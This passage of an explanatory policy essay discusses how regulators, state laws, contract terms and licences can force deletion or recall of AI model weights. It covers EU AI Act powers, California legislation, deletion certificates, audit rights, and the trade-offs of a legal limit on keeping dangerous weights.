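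The case suggests that public pressure can lead to deletion without an order from a regulator. But the deletion came about 12 years after the transfer, and the public evidence for it is the company's own statement. Deleting models from Clarifai's systems would also not remove any that customers had installed on their own systems.

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider fails to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

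It is doubtful that a recall would reach stored copies. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, which are the products built around models. Recall means getting a system back from the organizations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. Withdrawal means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Neither definition mentions deletion. If the same meanings apply to models, a provider could take back every customer's copy and still keep the original weights in its archive.

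The power to request risk-reducing measures may go further. The Commission could argue that a stored copy is itself a systemic risk because someone could steal or redeploy it, and ask the provider to delete it or restrict access to it. A provider might reply that the Act regulates models on the EU market and that an offline backup is not on it. The Commission, and eventually the EU's courts, would have to settle that.

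For open weights, the Commission can ask the provider to take down the official page and publish a warning, but the provider cannot retrieve the files from people who downloaded them. A recall would work best for models that only a few identified businesses have received.

### State laws and safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes and transfers. It does not require developers to delete older weights after they remove a capability.

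An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely. The requirement covered only models and derivatives under the developer's control, so it would not have applied to published weights on other people's machines. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Developers' safety frameworks also treat weights mainly as something to protect from theft. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, describes security controls for models with dangerous capabilities. Good security reduces the risk from a backup, but a company can meet a security requirement for years without deciding whether it still needs the backup.

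### Contract terms

Since these laws cover outside copies poorly, the best time to arrange a recall is before handing over the weights. A customer that receives them under an ordinary software licence may have no duty to delete a version that still works. The company could include the following terms:

| Term | What the recipient agrees to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version limit | Stop using a withdrawn version within 7 days | It does not remove stored files |
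| Deletion deadline | Delete other copies within 30 days and backups within 90 | Legal holds and locked backups may cause delays |
| Certificate | Give a signed list of the files deleted, with hashes, locations and dates | It leaves out copies the recipient doesn't know about |
| Audit right | Let an auditor examine storage logs and test a restored backup | Customers may refuse access to confidential systems |
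| Notice of derived models | Report each fine-tuned, merged, distilled or compressed version within 14 days | An employee may make one without reporting it |
| Onward transfers | Pass the weights only to people who accept the same terms | Control weakens at each step |

Deletion deadlines have to match the recipient's systems. If a customer locks its backups for 90 days, it can't keep a promise to delete everything within 30 days unless it stores the weights under a separate encryption key. The company should check this before signing, while the customer can still change how it makes backups.

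A certificate that lists the deleted files is much more useful than a statement that everything is gone. If the company's records show that a customer downloaded the model three times, but the customer's certificate lists two complete copies, the company can ask about the third. It can also compare the hashes with those of the files it supplied, and check that the certificate includes every derived model the customer reported.

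Customers may consider their fine-tuning secret, so when they notify the company of a derived model, the contract could let them report only its hash, the fine-tuning method, the date and where they keep it, without revealing the training data. The company could then ask them to delete the model or send it to an independent tester.

Customers also have to be willing to cooperate. If the treated version is worse at their work, they have a reason to delay the change and keep the old file. The company could reduce this incentive by sending a tested replacement with the recall notice, paying for the work of switching, or refunding customers who cannot use the treated version. Penalties for missing the deadline may also help, but heavy ones could discourage a customer from admitting that it has found a forgotten copy. It would be better to excuse late discoveries that the customer reports promptly.

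Licences for open weights can include similar terms, but these are much harder to enforce. A developer that doesn't know who has its weights cannot ask them for certificates or send auditors. The original licence for Stable Diffusion required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, yet people kept using version 1.5 long after newer versions appeared. VibeVoice's MIT licence had no such condition and allowed anyone to copy and redistribute the model.

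### Whether the law should limit retention

A government could require developers to delete untreated weights, or move them to a restricted archive, within a fixed period after confirming that the weights have a severe capability. The main argument for such a rule is that other people bear much of the risk. A company will tend to keep an old backup longer than the public would want, because keeping it avoids the work of finding it and the company may want it as a fallback. A legal deadline would also give staff a reason to build an inventory of copies before an emergency.

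Researchers could object that old models are valuable evidence about how AI systems work, and that outsiders can repeat many unlearning experiments only if they have the original weights. A rule that covered everyone would also make lawbreakers of thousands of people who have an old download, while doing little to stop attackers. It would make more sense to apply the rule only to developers and the organizations they supply directly, and to exempt models whose weights are already public. Researchers could use the remaining originals on restricted machines.

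Deletion can also destroy evidence, and the FTC's Everalbum order offers a workable way to handle this. The company could keep material that the law required it to preserve, but it had to describe it to the FTC and name the specific legal duty. Within 30 days after that duty ended, the company had to swear that it had deleted the material. A general retention rule could use the same procedure to stop companies from citing "possible litigation" indefinitely as a reason to keep material.

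Storing copies costs little compared with finding them, treating derived models and checking deleted backups. A large laboratory can afford this work, but a small company that fine-tunes a licensed model may have nobody to do it. The developer that supplied the model could provide the hashes and search tools, and smaller companies could have more time.

More seriously, a deletion deadline that starts when a company confirms a dangerous capability gives the company a reason not to look for one. A company that never tested its models could keep their weights indefinitely. The rule would therefore have to come with mandatory testing, preferably some of it by outsiders, and the deadline would have to apply no matter who found the capability. Otherwise, the rule could leave regulators knowing less about which old models are dangerous.
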